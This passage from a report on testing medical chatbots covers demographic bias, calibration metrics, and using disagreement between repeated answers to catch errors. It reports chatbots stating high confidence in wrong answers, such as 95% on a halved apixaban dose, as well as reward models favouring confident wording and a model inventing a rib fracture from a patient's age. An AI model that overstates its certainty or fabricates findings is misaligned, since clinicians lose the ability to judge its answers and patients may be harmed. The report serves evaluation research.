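| Extra spaces | 6.4% | 3.6% |

Neutral rewording also changes answers, so the first column alone is weak evidence of bias. The second column is more worrying, because random changes should raise the level of care roughly as often as they lower it. Extra spaces widened the gap between the sexes, with about 7% more errors for female patients than for male patients. Patients with limited English or little computer experience are more likely to send messages with such flaws, so a model can disadvantage them even without a demographic label.

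A computer rule added the spaces and typing errors, so the medical content stayed intact. This is less certain for the tone and gender changes, because a small language model, Llama 3 8B, rewrote those messages. The colorful versions were 10% to 15% longer than the originals, and the rewriting may have changed how serious the symptoms seemed. All four models are now old, so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

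### Anchoring and other cognitive biases

Unlike demographic bias, which depends on who the patient is, cognitive bias is a faulty habit of reasoning that can affect any patient. Anchoring, for example, means holding on to a first impression after the evidence has changed. If an emergency doctor writes "probably gastritis" in Mrs. Berger's notes and the model then plays down her falling hemoglobin, it has anchored on the first diagnosis. By this report's definition, the doctor's guess biases the model only to the extent that the model gives it more weight than it deserves as evidence. Pan and colleagues used misleading cues like this in their DAS attacks.

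*Modeling Cognitive and Implicit Biases in Multi-Agent Medical Systems for Clinical Diagnoses* tested both kinds of bias in simulated consultations, with one model playing the doctor and questioning another that played the patient. Before some consultations, the researchers gave the doctor model one of 22 cognitive or 11 demographic cues. For one cognitive cue, they told it that it had seen three cancer patients with similar symptoms that week.

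Cues that distort how a doctor weighs a possible diagnosis, including anchoring, reduced language-model accuracy by 18% on licensing-exam cases and 8% on harder cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Cues that affect the final decision, such as stopping the search too early, reduced accuracy more on the harder cases, by 15%. Demographic cues reduced accuracy by 12% on both sets.

The demographic figure measures how far the model followed an instruction to be biased, not how prejudiced it already was. The cues told the model, acting as the doctor, that it was uncomfortable with the patient and did not trust the patient's judgment because of, say, "a particular race", without naming the race. This helps judge the danger of a bad prompt, but finding a bias the model already has requires a counterfactual test with no such instruction.

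A patient's age can mislead a model in a way that combines the two kinds of bias. Shin, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, had GPT-4o mini, Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer 2,000 simulated patients' questions about 200 radiology reports. Each model answered once with the report alone and once with the patient's age, sex, race and insurance added.

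One report concerned an 87-year-old injured in a fall. Its conclusion was "no relevant change", and it did not confirm a rib fracture. With the patient's details added, a model's answer to the patient described a rib fracture, "especially at age 87", and included advice on managing it. The patient had asked what was in the report, which doesn't depend on age. A doctor deciding whether to order a scan should consider age, because old age makes a fracture after a fall more likely.

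Across all the answers, adding patient details raised the odds of an inaccurate or incomplete answer by 11% (95% confidence interval 0 to 24%). In 317 of 6,000 pairs (5.3%), a good answer became worse, and 94 of these contained a fabrication linked to the added details. The failure rate was about 9%, so an 11% rise in the odds is an increase of just under one percentage point, which means that roughly 4% of answers must have improved. Some changes in both directions were probably ordinary variation, which the models show even at the temperature of zero used here. The study gives only weak evidence that patient details make answers worse overall, although the rib fracture example shows that a model can follow a demographic expectation instead of the text.

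### When a test finds no difference

The UT Southwestern result on race is encouraging, but "no consistent harm" across models and hospitals doesn't mean that every model was safe. A hospital will use one model, so it needs the result for that model.

Small tests are even less conclusive. *From Promising Capability to Pervasive Bias* (2025) cites earlier research in which demographic information did not affect a model's triage performance. In 2023, *The Accuracy and Potential Racial and Ethnic Biases of GPT-4* added "Black" or "White" to 45 cases. Even if this changed none of 45 answers, the true rate of changed answers could still be about 6%. Dividing a larger test into many scenarios can also leave too few runs in each. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Mount Sinai raises concerns over ChatGPT triage safety*, Mount Sinai's test of ChatGPT Health varied race, gender and access to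 care over 960 runs. Each of its 60 scenarios had only 16 runs.

A non-significant result is compatible with no difference between groups, but it may also be compatible with a harmful one. Suppose a model under-triages 100 of 1,000 white patients and 120 of 1,000 Black patients. The difference of two percentage points is not significant because its 95% confidence interval, about −0.7 to +4.7 points, includes zero. But the interval also includes differences as large as about 47 more missed emergencies per 1,000 Black patients than per 1,000 white patients.

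To show that a model is fair enough, a tester has to decide in advance how large a difference would be acceptable, and the whole confidence interval must then lie within that limit. If the limit were one percentage point, the example would fail. A statistically significant difference isn't necessarily important, because with hundreds of thousands of answers even a tiny difference can be significant.

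### What prompting and tuning achieve

Huang and colleagues tried two remedies, each on the model that had shown the most bias in a given condition. One was to raise the model's reasoning effort from off or minimum, the settings used in the main test, to high or maximum. This reduced the bias, but recommendations still shifted toward less care as notes contained more stigmatizing phrases. In the cirrhosis case, the benefit for Gemini nearly disappeared when the note contained the most such phrases.

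The other remedy had the model rewrite the note in neutral language before making the decision. The prompt included definitions of doubt, blame and maligning, and an instruction to keep all the clinical facts. This worked less well than extra reasoning, apparently because the models failed to recognize some of the wording that influenced them. A hospital that relied on this step might wrongly believe it had removed the bias.

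Deleting demographic labels doesn't fully solve the problem either. In the MIT study, removing gender also changed recommendations, and the researchers found gaps between the groups that a model inferred to be male or female from the remaining text. Deletion would also hide information a doctor needs, such as whether a patient is pregnant.

Tuning changes the model itself. A developer could train it on pairs of cases and add a penalty whenever the two answers differ:

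total loss = ordinary training loss + *λ* × difference between the paired answers,

where *λ* sets how much fairness counts against the other goals of training. *Modeling Cognitive and Implicit Biases in Multi-Agent Medical Systems for Clinical Diagnoses* recommends building counterfactual fairness into training in this general way. The developer would have to leave out pairs that should get different answers, or the penalty would teach the model to ignore pregnancy. Extra training did reduce compliance with illogical drug requests, so tuning can correct a specific fault. Huang and colleagues call for tuning against stigmatizing language but did not test it, and good evidence that it makes medical decisions fairer is still lacking.

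Researchers can also change how a model represents a patient's demographics while it is running. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025) found that three open models store information about a patient's gender in a small part of the network. Changing that information altered the patient cases the models wrote and their predictions of depression risk. Information about race was more spread out and harder to change. The method requires access to the model's internals, which users of commercial chatbots don't have, and switching off gender information would also affect decisions in which gender matters.

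### Matching clinicians or correcting them

Removing bias requires a standard for the right answer. Clinicians' decisions are the obvious choice because they are plentiful and often reflect knowledge that a short case description leaves out. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) therefore compares how changes in gender, style and format affect the treatment choices of models and clinicians.

Agreement with clinicians is a poor goal where clinicians treat patients unequally. A model trained to match past triage decisions could score well by under-triaging Black men disproportionately, as the clinicians did. Clinicians would not be a safe standard for responding to stigmatizing language either. Huang and colleagues cite experiments in which doctors who read stigmatizing notes also treated patients less aggressively.

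Clinicians may be the better guide for handling typing errors and tone. Medical Economics' *Even a small typo can throw off AI medical advice* reports that changes in style and tone did not affect doctors' judgment in follow-up research, which was then still under review. If that result holds, a model that matched the doctors would be fairer than the ones in the MIT study.

Correcting for bias in medical practice can introduce new errors. A developer who knows that hospitals under-triage Black patients could make the model rate every Black patient as more urgent. Average urgency ratings might then look fairer, but the model would still be using race to judge urgency. Some patients would get procedures they didn't need, and a Black patient whose emergency the model failed to recognize might still be ranked too low.

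Jarrett and colleagues check the models against what happened to each patient rather than against clinicians' opinions. They recommend that hospitals do the same with their own past cases before letting a model influence triage. However, outcomes can also reflect bias. If staff made one group wait longer, more of its members may have deteriorated because of the delay, and the model would learn to treat that deterioration as a sign that they were sicker on arrival. For a decision with a clear clinical rule, such as Mrs. Berger's apixaban dose, testers can judge the model against the rule, which does not take race into account.

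## Whether stated confidence matches accuracy

The chatbot that gave Mrs. Berger's doctor half the correct apixaban dose also wrote that it was 95% sure. Testing whether such figures are reliable requires comparing stated confidence with accuracy over many answers. In a 2026 study using medical exam questions, the best models' stated confidence was within about six percentage points of their accuracy on average. But in several other tests, models' confidence was nearly as high for wrong answers as for right ones.

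### Calibration and discrimination

A well-calibrated model is right 80% of the time when it states 80% confidence. A model is overconfident if its confidence exceeds its accuracy, and underconfident if the reverse is true. Discrimination is how well a confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones. A doctor needs calibration to know how far to trust a stated confidence, and discrimination to know which answers to check.

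A model can have good calibration or good discrimination without the other. If it gets 60% of its answers right and states 60% confidence for all of them, its calibration is perfect, but a doctor can't use the stated confidence to tell which answers are wrong. Another model might state 99% for every right answer and 95% for every wrong one. A doctor who knew this could catch every error by rejecting anything below 97%, so the model's discrimination is perfect, but its calibration is very poor because none of the answers given at 95% is right.

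Expected calibration error (ECE) is the most common measure of calibration. Testers sort the answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps:

ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ/*n*) × |accₘ − confₘ|,

where *n* is the number of answers, *n*ₘ is the number in bin *m*, and accₘ and confₘ are the accuracy and average confidence in that bin. Zero is perfect.

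The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome:

Brier score = (1/*n*) × Σ (*p* − *y*)²,

where *p* is the confidence in an answer and *y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better, and a model that always states 50% scores 0.25.

AUROC, which Farrow and colleagues used to test scoring rubrics, measures only discrimination. For confidence scores, it is the share of all pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence, counting ties as half. Medical papers also use AUROC to measure how well a model separates patients who have a disease from those who don't. A model can do that well even when its confidence is a poor indicator of which answers are wrong.

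Suppose a chatbot answers ten questions, stating 90% confidence in five answers and 60% in the other five. It gets three right in each group.

- **ECE:** The gap is 0.30 in the 90% bin and zero in the 60% bin. Each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15.
- **Brier score:** At 90%, each right answer adds 0.01 and each wrong one 0.81. At 60%, they add 0.16 and 0.36. The total is 3 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.81 + 3 × 0.16 + 2 × 0.36 = 2.85, and dividing by ten gives 0.285.
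- **AUROC:** Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in six pairs and the lower in six, and the other 12 are ties. The AUROC is (6 + 6)/24 = 0.5.

The chatbot's 90% answers are no more likely to be right than its 60% answers, so its stated confidence doesn't help a reader tell right answers from wrong ones. Its Brier score would have been better if it had stated 50% every time. The table compares the chatbot with the two models described above, assuming that each also gets six of ten answers right and that each confidence level has its own bin.

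| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for five answers and 60% for five | 0.15 | 0.285 | 0.5 |
| 60% for every answer | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 99% for right answers, 95% for wrong ones | 0.386 | 0.361 | 1.0 |

The measures can also rank real models differently. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models for Four-Class Benchmark*, a 2026 test on blistering diseases of the mouth, Claude had a better Brier score than Gemini (0.047 against 0.056), but Gemini had a much better ECE (0.083 against 0.251). This can happen because the Brier score rewards discrimination as well as calibration. A vendor that reports only one of these scores may have chosen the one that makes its model look better.

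### Stated confidence and token probability

A chatbot writes "I am 95% sure" one token at a time, like the rest of its answer. It produces "95" as a likely continuation of the text and does not read the number off the calculation that produced the answer. The probability that the model assigned to its tokens is a separate number. For example, a model could give the word "restart" a probability of 62%, select it, and then write that it is 95% sure.

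On multiple-choice questions, testers can measure a model's confidence by the probability it assigns to its chosen answer. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) used this measure on questions from the American medical licensing exam. When GPT-4 assigned its answer a probability of about 0.96, it was right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at a similar probability.

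This method doesn't work for free text. "Restart it today" and "She can take it again from today" are the same advice, but the model divides its probability between them and every other wording. The probability of any one wording is therefore tiny, even if the model would give the same advice in every run.

Most doctors and patients see a model's confidence only in the number it states or the tone of its answer. According to *Just how sure are you?* (2026), stated confidence is the most practical kind because it needs no access to the model's internals and people can understand it directly. But it is poorly calibrated unless developers train the model further.

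### How preference training damages calibration

Pretraining tends to produce good calibration, and *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains why. Suppose a model gives its favored answers a probability of 70% but is right only 60% of the time. It could predict its training text better by lowering those probabilities, and pretraining adjusts the weights to make such easy improvements.

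Training that maximizes a reward has the opposite effect. Suppose restarting apixaban is the right advice in 70% of cases that look like Mrs. Berger's, and the model gets one point for each right answer. If it recommends restarting in 70% of its answers and holding in 30%, it scores 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 points on average. If it always recommends restarting, it scores 0.70. Training therefore pushes the probability of "restart" toward 100%, although the advice is right in only 70% of cases.

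In 2023, the probabilities that the pretrained GPT-4 model gave its answers to multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy. They matched much less closely after the further training that turned the model into a chatbot.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested this more widely, in over 650 experiments on general knowledge and mathematics with models of up to 72 billion parameters. They measured confidence by how many of 50 sampled answers agreed in meaning. Nearly all the pretrained models were well calibrated when they answered directly. Models with further training were often miscalibrated, and typically overconfident. For example, a version of Mistral 7B whose further training used only sample answers stayed fairly well calibrated, while a version with preference training was significantly miscalibrated.

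Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, investigated the reward model as a possible cause of overconfident statements. A reward model learns to predict which answers people prefer, then scores the chatbot's answers during training. The researchers attached a high confidence score (7 to 10) to one copy of each answer and a low score (0 to 3) to another. The reward models consistently rated the high-confidence copy above the other, whether the answer was good or bad. A chatbot trained on such rewards would learn to state high confidence. In two pairs of small models, the versions with preference training did state mostly high scores, while their predecessors used more of the scale.

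Leng and colleagues then tried to remove the incentive. One of their methods adjusts the reward as follows:

adjusted reward = *r* + 2 × (*r* − *a*) × (*s* − 0.5),

where *r* is the reward for the answer without its confidence statement, *a* is a running average of recent rewards, and *s* is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. If an answer scores one point below average, stating 0.9 costs the model 0.8 points and stating 0.1 earns it 0.8. Their other method retrains the reward model itself to prefer high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. With Llama 3 8B, this second method reduced the ECE on school mathematics by 6.4 percentage points compared with ordinary preference training, and accuracy rose by 2.7 points.

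Both methods rate answers by people's preferences, so a fluent answer with the wrong apixaban dose could still earn a bonus for stating high confidence. The tests were not specifically medical. According to *Just how sure are you?*, attempts to improve calibration in medicine have relied on changing the prompt rather than training the model.

Reasoning before answering can also disturb calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that pretraining can correct a model's confidence only if the model can predict, before it starts writing, which answer it will probably reach, and it can't do this on a hard mathematics problem. When pretrained models reasoned step by step on mathematics, they became underconfident, because their most common answer was almost always right but many runs reached a different one. Models with further training were underconfident on school problems and overconfident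 on competition-style ones. These models were prompted to reason, so the results may not apply to models trained to reason, several of which are included in the medical tests below.

### Confidence on medical exam questions

*Large language models in healthcare*, a 2026 review, found that only a minority of medical studies report calibration, and that the models in those studies were often overconfident in false statements.

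Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, tested 12 models from 2024 or earlier on 655 exam questions from five specialties. They worded each question three ways and had the models divide 100% among its four options. GPT-4o was right 74% of the time with a mean confidence of 63%, while Qwen2-7B, a small model, was right 46% of the time with a mean confidence of 76%. Less accurate models tended to be more confident (correlation −0.40).

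Confidence also barely changed when a model was wrong. The paper reports that the largest difference in mean confidence between right and wrong answers was 5.4 percentage points, for GPT-4o, but its table shows 5.9 for Llama 3 70B. Qwen2-7B was about two points more confident when it was wrong. If the table's spread for GPT-4o describes individual answers, a 5.4-point gap corresponds to an AUROC of only about 0.6. A doctor who double-checked GPT-4o's least confident answers would catch a few more errors than one who checked the same number at random, but would still miss many.

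In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 2,000 medical exam questions from MedMCQA, 100 from each of 20 specialties. Each model first answered a question and explained its choice. A second prompt then showed the model its answer and asked it to rate its certainty from 0 to 100. The table gives averages across specialties.

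| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

A hospital can't infer a model's calibration from its accuracy. Gemini 2.5 was the second most accurate model but only fifth in calibration, because it was overconfident. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-mini were equally accurate, but Claude's calibration error was a third lower.

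Small differences in the table mean little. On 100 questions, a model that always states 90% confidence and has a true accuracy of 90% would still show an average ECE of about 0.024 by chance, and using several bins would raise that figure. The models may also use the confidence scale differently, as Boie and colleagues point out, which may explain part of the gap between vendors.

Boie and colleagues overinterpret an ECE of 0.10 when they equate it with at least one confidently wrong recommendation in ten. A model with a stated confidence of 80% on every answer and an accuracy of 90% also has an ECE of 0.10, but it is underconfident. ECE also doesn't measure discrimination, which is whether confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A model with a stated confidence of 89% on every answer and an accuracy of 89% would have a better ECE than every model in the table, but its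 confidence would not help a doctor identify errors.

### Confidence about patients and images

Ay, Tüfek Öztan and colleagues (2026) tested a model's stated confidence on real patients' data in a study from Turkey, *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage*. The patients had bled around the brain from a burst aneurysm. In the days after such a bleed, some patients develop delayed cerebral ischemia, a shortage of blood supply that can damage the brain. In May 2026, the researchers gave GPT-5.5 Thinking, a reasoning model, the records of 216 patients, first from day 1 only, then with day 3 added, then with day 5 added. Each time, the model estimated the risk of this complication and separately stated its confidence in the estimate.

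The risk estimates separated patients who developed the complication from those who did not with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.75, close to that of two intensive care specialists (0.71 to 0.76). The estimates' Brier score was 0.183 to 0.189, modestly better than the 0.21 that would result from giving every patient the complication's actual frequency of 30% as their risk.

The model's separate confidence rating added very little, and an intensive care doctor would have done better to ignore it and use the model's risk estimate. The rating averaged 74.0 to 74.6 for correct predictions and 73.0 to 73.1 for incorrect ones. Predictions with a confidence of 75 or more were wrong less often than the others, but about a quarter of them were still wrong. The rating was also less repeatable than the risk estimate. When the researchers ran 20 patients' records through the model three times, agreement between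 runs was 0.97 for the risk estimate and 0.53 for the confidence rating, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

Older models did no better on images. *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline* tested three models on X-rays of children's wrists. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave a confidence of 90 for 99.4% of the images. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's confidence averaged 79.0 when right and 79.2 when wrong, and GPT-4o was more confident when wrong (65.4) than when right (56.1). In the radiology test by Shin and colleagues, the models presented 88.4% of their worst errors with high confidence.

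### Unfamiliar cases

Calibration measured on ordinary exam questions may not hold for unusual cases. Kim, Podlasek and colleagues wrote 100 questions to provoke the Einstellung effect, in which a familiar pattern stops people from seeing a better solution (*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, 2025). Each question contains a cue for a routine answer and a detail that makes that answer wrong.

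One question, for example, describes a patient who takes an anticoagulant, a common cue for bleeding in the brain, but who has no brain. GPT-4o still suggested a brain bleed, which is impossible in this patient. In a question about measuring blood pressure in a patient with an amputated limb, o1 claimed that special cuffs can measure it on the forehead, but no such cuffs exist. About half the questions offered the option of seeking more information, which tested whether a model could identify when it had too little information to act.

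Five physicians answered an average of 66% of the questions correctly. The best of the models, all released by January 2025, were DeepSeek-R1 at 52%, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 50%, and o1 at 48%. The researchers measured confidence by how often a model repeated its answer over 15 runs. By that measure, even these four were overconfident. Accuracy and Brier scores were much worse than on a standard set of clinical knowledge questions. On the 20 questions that most of the physicians missed, DeepSeek-R1 gave mostly right answers to 45% and mostly wrong answers to 40%, and its answers were mixed on only 15%.

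The researchers designed these questions to mislead, and they acknowledge that doctors are unlikely to meet such cases in practice. The accuracy figures are therefore a poor guide to everyday performance, and newer models may do better. But the results show that good calibration on standard questions does not guarantee good calibration on cases that break the usual pattern, and doctors are more likely to ask for help with unusual cases than with routine ones.

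In Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026), Maximin Lange, a researcher at King's College London, says that a model's recommendations for patients unlike those in its training data carried the same numerical confidence as for a textbook case. Lange says a thoughtful clinician would have asked for more information. This is an observation, not a measured result.

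The same article describes a test of 21 models on 29 clinical cases, published in April 2026. The models were often much better at naming the final diagnosis than at keeping a broad list of possible diagnoses while the evidence was incomplete. Reasoning models were only slightly better at this than the others. An exam that scores only the final answer would not detect this premature certainty.

### Are larger models better calibrated?

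Several of these tests suggest that larger or newer models are better calibrated. Within the GPT-5 family, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.063 for the full model and about 0.09 for the two smaller versions. Kim and colleagues found smaller models more overconfident on their questions, and GPT-4's token probabilities were far better calibrated than those of GPT-3.5.

Part of this improvement may come from higher accuracy alone. If a model always states 90% confidence, its ECE falls from 0.30 to zero as its accuracy rises from 60% to 90%, even though its stated confidence still doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Higher accuracy also limits how overconfident a model can be. A model that is right half the time can overstate its accuracy by up to 50 percentage points, while one that is right 90% of the time can overstate it by at most 10.

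Some studies have not found that larger or more capable models are better calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues found no link between capability and calibration in pretrained models that answered directly, and even models with under a billion weights were well calibrated. They note that earlier studies of multiple-choice questions found that calibration improved with size, so the result may depend on how researchers measure confidence. Omar and colleagues found no consistent relationship between size and the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers. For Qwen2, a tenfold increase in size changed this difference from about −2 to +2 percentage points, which is still too small to be useful.

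Larger models are often better calibrated than smaller ones in the same family, but size predicts calibration poorly across families. Gemini 2.5 was no better calibrated than GPT-5-nano, though it was clearly more accurate. Developers' training choices probably matter at least as much as size, but none of the medical studies isolated their effect.

### What a good average can hide

Overconfidence on some questions can cancel out underconfidence on others. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and states 90% confidence every time. It gets 760 of 800 routine questions right (95%) and 140 of 200 questions about patients with several interacting diseases (70%). Overall it is right 90% of the time, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. But for a patient in the second group, such as one with a recent bleed and a risk of stroke, the chance of error would be 30%, not the 10% implied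 by the stated confidence.

Boie and colleagues found large differences in calibration between specialties. The average ECE across their six models was 0.041 for questions about skin disease and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were consistently overconfident. They suggest that skin disease may be better represented in training data and have clearer right answers. They did not test this explanation, and the questions may also have differed in difficulty. A clinic that used one of these models for advice on prevention could not rely on the model's average calibration across specialties.

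The same problem can affect patient groups. If a model is less accurate for patients who write in imperfect English but states the same confidence, it is overconfident for those patients. If they make up 5% of the test, even a gap of 20 percentage points between confidence and accuracy adds at most 0.01 to the overall ECE. Boie and colleagues compared specialties, not patient groups. Exam questions are also a poor way to find such gaps because professionals write them in a uniform style.

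A hospital would have to measure calibration separately for each specialty and patient group, which takes many cases. With 100 answers from a group, a model that is right 90% of the time could easily score from 84% to 96%, so a gap of five percentage points between its stated confidence and its accuracy could go unnoticed. With 1,000 answers, the range narrows to 88% to 92%.

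## Using uncertainty to catch wrong answers

Developers can use variation between runs as a warning, although it misleads a doctor who sees only one answer. If a model contradicts itself when asked the same question ten times, either some of its answers are wrong or the question has no settled answer. In several medical tests, this variation separated right answers from wrong ones better than the model's stated confidence did, but it works poorly on some clinical tasks.

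### From ten answers to one number

The software first asks the model the same question several times, with random draws switched on. It then sorts the answers into groups with the same meaning and calculates how widely they are spread over the groups. The measure of spread is entropy, in bits:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the share of answers in group *i*.

Suppose Mrs. Berger's doctor asks when she should restart apixaban, and the software collects ten answers. Six advise restarting before she goes home, three advise waiting a week, and one advises waiting for a second endoscopy. The entropy is 0.6 × 0.74 + 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 1.30 bits. The table compares this with other possible results.

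| How the ten answers split | Share of the largest group | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 100% | 0 |
| 9 and 1 | 90% | 0.47 |
| 6 and 4 | 60% | 0.97 |
| 6, 3 and 1 | 60% | 1.30 |
| 6 and four single answers | 60% | 1.77 |
| All different | 10% | 3.32 |

The share of answers in the largest group is a simpler signal, but it doesn't reflect how the other answers are spread. Both measures depend on grouping answers by meaning. Without it, ten differently worded answers would score 3.32 bits even if they all gave the same advice.

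Farquhar and colleagues at OATML in Oxford published the method, called semantic entropy, in 2024. They grouped two answers together if each implied the other, which they judged using language models and specialized software. "Restart apixaban today at 5 mg" implies "Restart apixaban today", but the shorter answer doesn't imply a dose, so a strict program would separate them. This strictness can cause false alarms. In one example from the paper, a model dated the launch of a television service to "1998" in one answer and to "1 October 1998" in others, and the method counted the difference as uncertainty.

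Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. Entropy calculated from token probabilities, without grouping answers by meaning, scored 0.691. The models tested, such as LLaMA 2, are now old, and only one of the five question sets covered the life sciences.

A discharge summary needs a more elaborate check because it may mix correct and incorrect statements. OATML tested such a check on biographies written by GPT-4. Software split the texts into 150 factual claims, and a model wrote questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and high entropy among the answers marked the claim as doubtful.

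### Comparing the signals

Testoni and Calixto (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, compared several uncertainty signals in ten open models on 1,810 exam questions from 11 specialties. Semantic entropy did best overall. For a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, it reached an AUROC of 0.84 in the six most common specialties, against 0.66 for average token probability. They shuffled the answer options between runs, so disagreement could also reflect sensitivity to the order of the options. They cite an earlier study of older models in which agreement between samples also beat token probability and stated confidence on diagnosis and treatment questions.

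A model with a high AUROC can still be a poor choice if it is often wrong. Llama-3.2-3B, the smallest model in the comparison, answered only about 51% of the obstetrics and gynecology questions correctly, yet its entropy separated right from wrong answers in that specialty better than any other model's. A hospital using it could tell fairly well which answers to discard, but would have to discard about half of them.

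Testoni and Calixto also tested a signal that needs only one run. For two reasoning models, they counted the tokens, questions and uses of the word "Wait" in the written reasoning. A simple formula based on these counts reached an AUROC of 0.79 in one model and 0.77 in the other. They first had to fit the formula on questions with known answers, so a hospital would probably need to refit it for its own cases.

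The most direct comparison for newer commercial models is *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026). Four models answered 94 multiple-choice quiz cases 20 times each and stated their confidence every time. The researchers also devised a hybrid score, which multiplies the share of runs that chose an answer by the average confidence stated for it. If 60% of runs recommended restarting Mrs. Berger's apixaban, with an average confidence of 90%, that answer would score 54. The table gives the AUROC of each signal.

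| Model | First stated confidence | Average stated confidence | Entropy | Share of the most common answer | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.532 | 0.661 | 0.779 | 0.790 | 0.826 |
| GPT-5 | 0.719 | 0.659 | 0.755 | 0.740 | 0.767 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.706 | 0.636 | 0.671 | 0.668 | 0.676 |
| GPT-4o | 0.597 | 0.592 | 0.576 | 0.577 | 0.629 |

For Gemini 3 Pro, disagreement was a far better guide than the confidence stated in the first run. It was slightly better for GPT-5 and no better for the other two models. Han and colleagues conclude that the hybrid is the most reliable signal, although first-run confidence did better for Claude. With 94 cases, the 95% confidence intervals are mostly about 0.2 wide, so many of the differences could be due to chance. The researchers also devised the hybrid after collecting the data and tested it on the same cases, so it still needs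 a test on new ones.

Repeated sampling is slow and expensive. One GPT-5 answer took an average of 71 seconds and about 6,300 tokens, while 20 answers took about 29 minutes and 128,000 tokens. Ten runs appeared enough for stable results, and a developer could do them in parallel to shorten the wait, but this wouldn't reduce the cost. Using token probabilities would be cheaper, but companies may not release them. *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) had to leave OpenAI's reasoning models out of part of its tests for this reason.

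### A pre-registered test of seven models

Eryılmaz, Bahn and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Disagreement Detects Unreliable Large Language Model Responses in Medical Question Answering*, tested whether careful prompting prevents errors and whether disagreement between answers detects them. The study is an August 2026 preprint that has not passed peer review, but the researchers registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to select a favorable analysis afterward.

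Researchers tested seven open-weight models on five datasets with 12 prompting techniques, from asking for a direct answer to having the model verify its work in several passes. They ran each combination with ten random seeds. In 176 comparisons with a baseline prompt, careful prompting significantly improved accuracy 52 times and significantly reduced it 54 times. The best technique raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, while verification in several passes lowered it by an average of 1.5 points.

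The researchers then asked each question ten times with a plain prompt. Taking a majority vote, a common way to improve accuracy, raised it by only 0.15 percentage points. The entropy of the same answers was more useful, at least on some tasks. The last column of the table shows how much accuracy rose on the remaining answers when the researchers withheld the least certain half.

| Dataset | AUROC (95% confidence interval) | Gain in accuracy |
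|---|---|---|
| LongHealth (long patient records) | 0.73 (0.70 to 0.75) | 10.2 points |
| BioASQ (biomedical questions) | 0.69 (0.65 to 0.72) | 10.3 points |
| PubMedQA (questions about research abstracts) | 0.58 (0.56 to 0.60) | 4.9 points |
| MIMIC-IV-ED (where emergency patients go next) | 0.56 (0.53 to 0.58) | 4.3 points |

All four gains were larger than those from withholding the same number of answers at random. But the signal was weakest on the emergency task, which is the closest of the four to an urgent decision about a real patient. On free-text answers, grouping by mutual implication performed only slightly better than simple rules (0.692 against 0.686), so a more sophisticated way of comparing meanings would probably not have strengthened that signal much.

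### Errors that repeat

Wrong answers were hard to catch on the emergency task because the models often repeated them. On the long records, the models' ten answers agreed 94% of the time when the answer was right and 77% when it was wrong. On the emergency task, the figures were 83% and 79%, so disagreement was almost as common among right answers as among wrong ones. This may be because a hospital's decision to admit a patient depends partly on facts outside the record, such as whether anyone can care for the patient at home. A model can then reach the same reasonable conclusion in every run and still be wrong.

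Disagreement between runs can therefore expose arbitrary errors, which change from run to run, but not systematic ones. If a chatbot gives Mrs. Berger's apixaban dose as 2.5 mg in all ten runs, the entropy is zero, just as it would be if all ten gave the correct 5 mg. Eryılmaz and colleagues recommend using disagreement to decide which answers need checking, and never treating agreement as proof that an answer is right.

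This limit could become more serious as models improve. If better models make fewer arbitrary errors, a larger share of their remaining errors will be systematic. The ultrasound study doesn't show disagreement becoming less useful in better models. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate and most consistent of the four models tested, and disagreement flagged wrong answers better for it than for the other three. But one study of 94 cases can't settle the matter, so a hospital should measure again how well disagreement flags errors whenever it changes the language model inside its product.

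Checking for disagreement also flags some good answers. An entropy of 1.30 bits for Mrs. Berger may only mean that the question is open, so a doctor should review the case without assuming that the model's most common answer was wrong.

### When the right answer is missing

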